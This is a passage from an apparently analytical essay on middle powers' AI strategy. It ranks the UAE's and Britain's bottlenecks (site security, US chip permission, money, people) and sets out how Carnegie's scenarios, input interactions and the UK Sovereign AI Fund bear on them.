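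The UAE mainly wants to host other companies' computing, so its bottlenecks rank in a very different order. Money is near the bottom. Atlantic Council's *The new non-alignment* (2026) puts Gulf sovereign funds' 2025 investment in AI and digital infrastructure at more than $23 billion. Electricity isn't the tightest limit either, as long as the state keeps building power stations alongside the data centres.

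The tightest limit is probably the physical safety of the site, which none of the seven candidates covers. Gupta points out that the Amazon data centres Iran struck served customers from across the geopolitical spectrum, so having neutral customers is no protection. The growth-diagnostics signs fit well, since officials are already considering expensive ways around the danger, such as underground halls. The likelihood of another attack is unknown.

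American permission ranks second. The assumption that the chips have arrived covers only the first batch. A host has to replace its chips every few years, and this country's licence exemption is temporary. Skilled people rank third because foreign operators can bring many of their own.

If the UAE wanted to build a frontier model of its own, people and know-how would move to the top of its ranking. It has the capital that Britain lacks, but no local company whose engineers have trained a frontier model. BCG notes that the UAE is trying to attract such people. A war that began in February 2026 has probably made that harder.

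### When the order changes

Winter-Levy and colleagues at the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, argue that a middle power's choices should depend on how fast AI progresses and on the frontier premium, which is the gap between the best models and cheap ones. In the scenario they call Chokepoint World, progress is fast and the gap is large. One or a few developers have systems that others can't copy, and the United States has a motive and the means to restrict them. The other three scenarios are Tiered Access, Transform or Die, and Adopt for Advantage.

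Applied to Britain, the two variables change the order as follows.

| Progress | Gap | Building | Adapting and using |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | Large | Access to coding agents rises to second place, behind money | Access comes first |
| Slow | Large | Money and people lead, and slow remedies such as grid connections become more worthwhile | Access comes first, but there is time to negotiate |
| Fast | Small | Less reason to build | Skilled people come first, because firms must change quickly |
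| Slow | Small | Least reason to build | Skilled people come first, then specialised data |

According to the paper, the variables aren't independent, since heavy spending on compute could produce both fast progress and a large gap. Current evidence, such as METR's estimate for Anthropic, points to fast progress. The gap varies by user and is larger for a bank's security team than for its marketing department, so the two may need different policies.

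The formula also overstates the value of partial progress in some of these worlds, because it counts every step towards the frontier as a gain. Leicht doubts that getting close to the frontier is worth much. If Washington restricts access to the best models, a developer a few months behind can no longer see the models it is meant to follow, and if Washington doesn't, importing is cheaper. He accepts that such developers are useful for work with private data and weaken American companies' bargaining position. If he is right about the rest, having half of the leader's ability is worth far less than half as much as matching it, and a government that can't afford to reach the frontier should rank its bottlenecks for a different goal.

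Winter-Levy and colleagues recommend looking for leverage in the supply chain, which they consider valuable in almost every scenario. Britain's best-known candidate is Arm. According to BCG, the largest cloud companies use its designs for about half of their computing on general-purpose processors. But Japan's SoftBank bought Arm in 2016, so the British government may not be able to use this leverage.

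### Inputs that bring other inputs with them

The calculations so far change one input and hold the rest fixed, but in practice the inputs usually affect each other. Engineers want to work where the chips are, so if Britain already had a large cluster, it would also be more attractive to the people who left or who work for Google in London. If the chips alone doubled Britain's score for people from 0.3 to 0.6, doubling that score again would add only 3 per cent when training in Britain, compared with 6 per cent before. A survey of today's workforce would then overstate how badly the country needs a recruitment programme.

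Money is an even clearer case, because a developer mostly uses it to buy the other inputs. In the British example, with training abroad, doubling the money adds 65 per cent if nothing else changes. If the company's experienced staff also grows by a fifth because investors are taking it seriously, the gain is about 71 per cent. But if the score for people already includes everyone the company could hire with the extra money, the calculation counts those people twice.

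Strengthening some inputs weakens others. For example, a new British developer would probably try to hire staff from the AI Security Institute, which would help the developer but weaken the country's AI testing.

These interactions are one reason to relieve several constraints together. In an objection Lippolis describes, the economist Francisco Rodríguez asked why a government must remove one constraint completely when it could halve two. The inventors of growth diagnostics also often recommend several targets in their reports on real countries. The UK Sovereign AI Fund offers startups money, fast-track visas and computing time together. But each part of such a bundle has to be large enough for the goal. The fund offers a company up to 1 million hours of chip time, while SK Telecom used about 2.6 million to pretrain A.X K1, a model far below the frontier.
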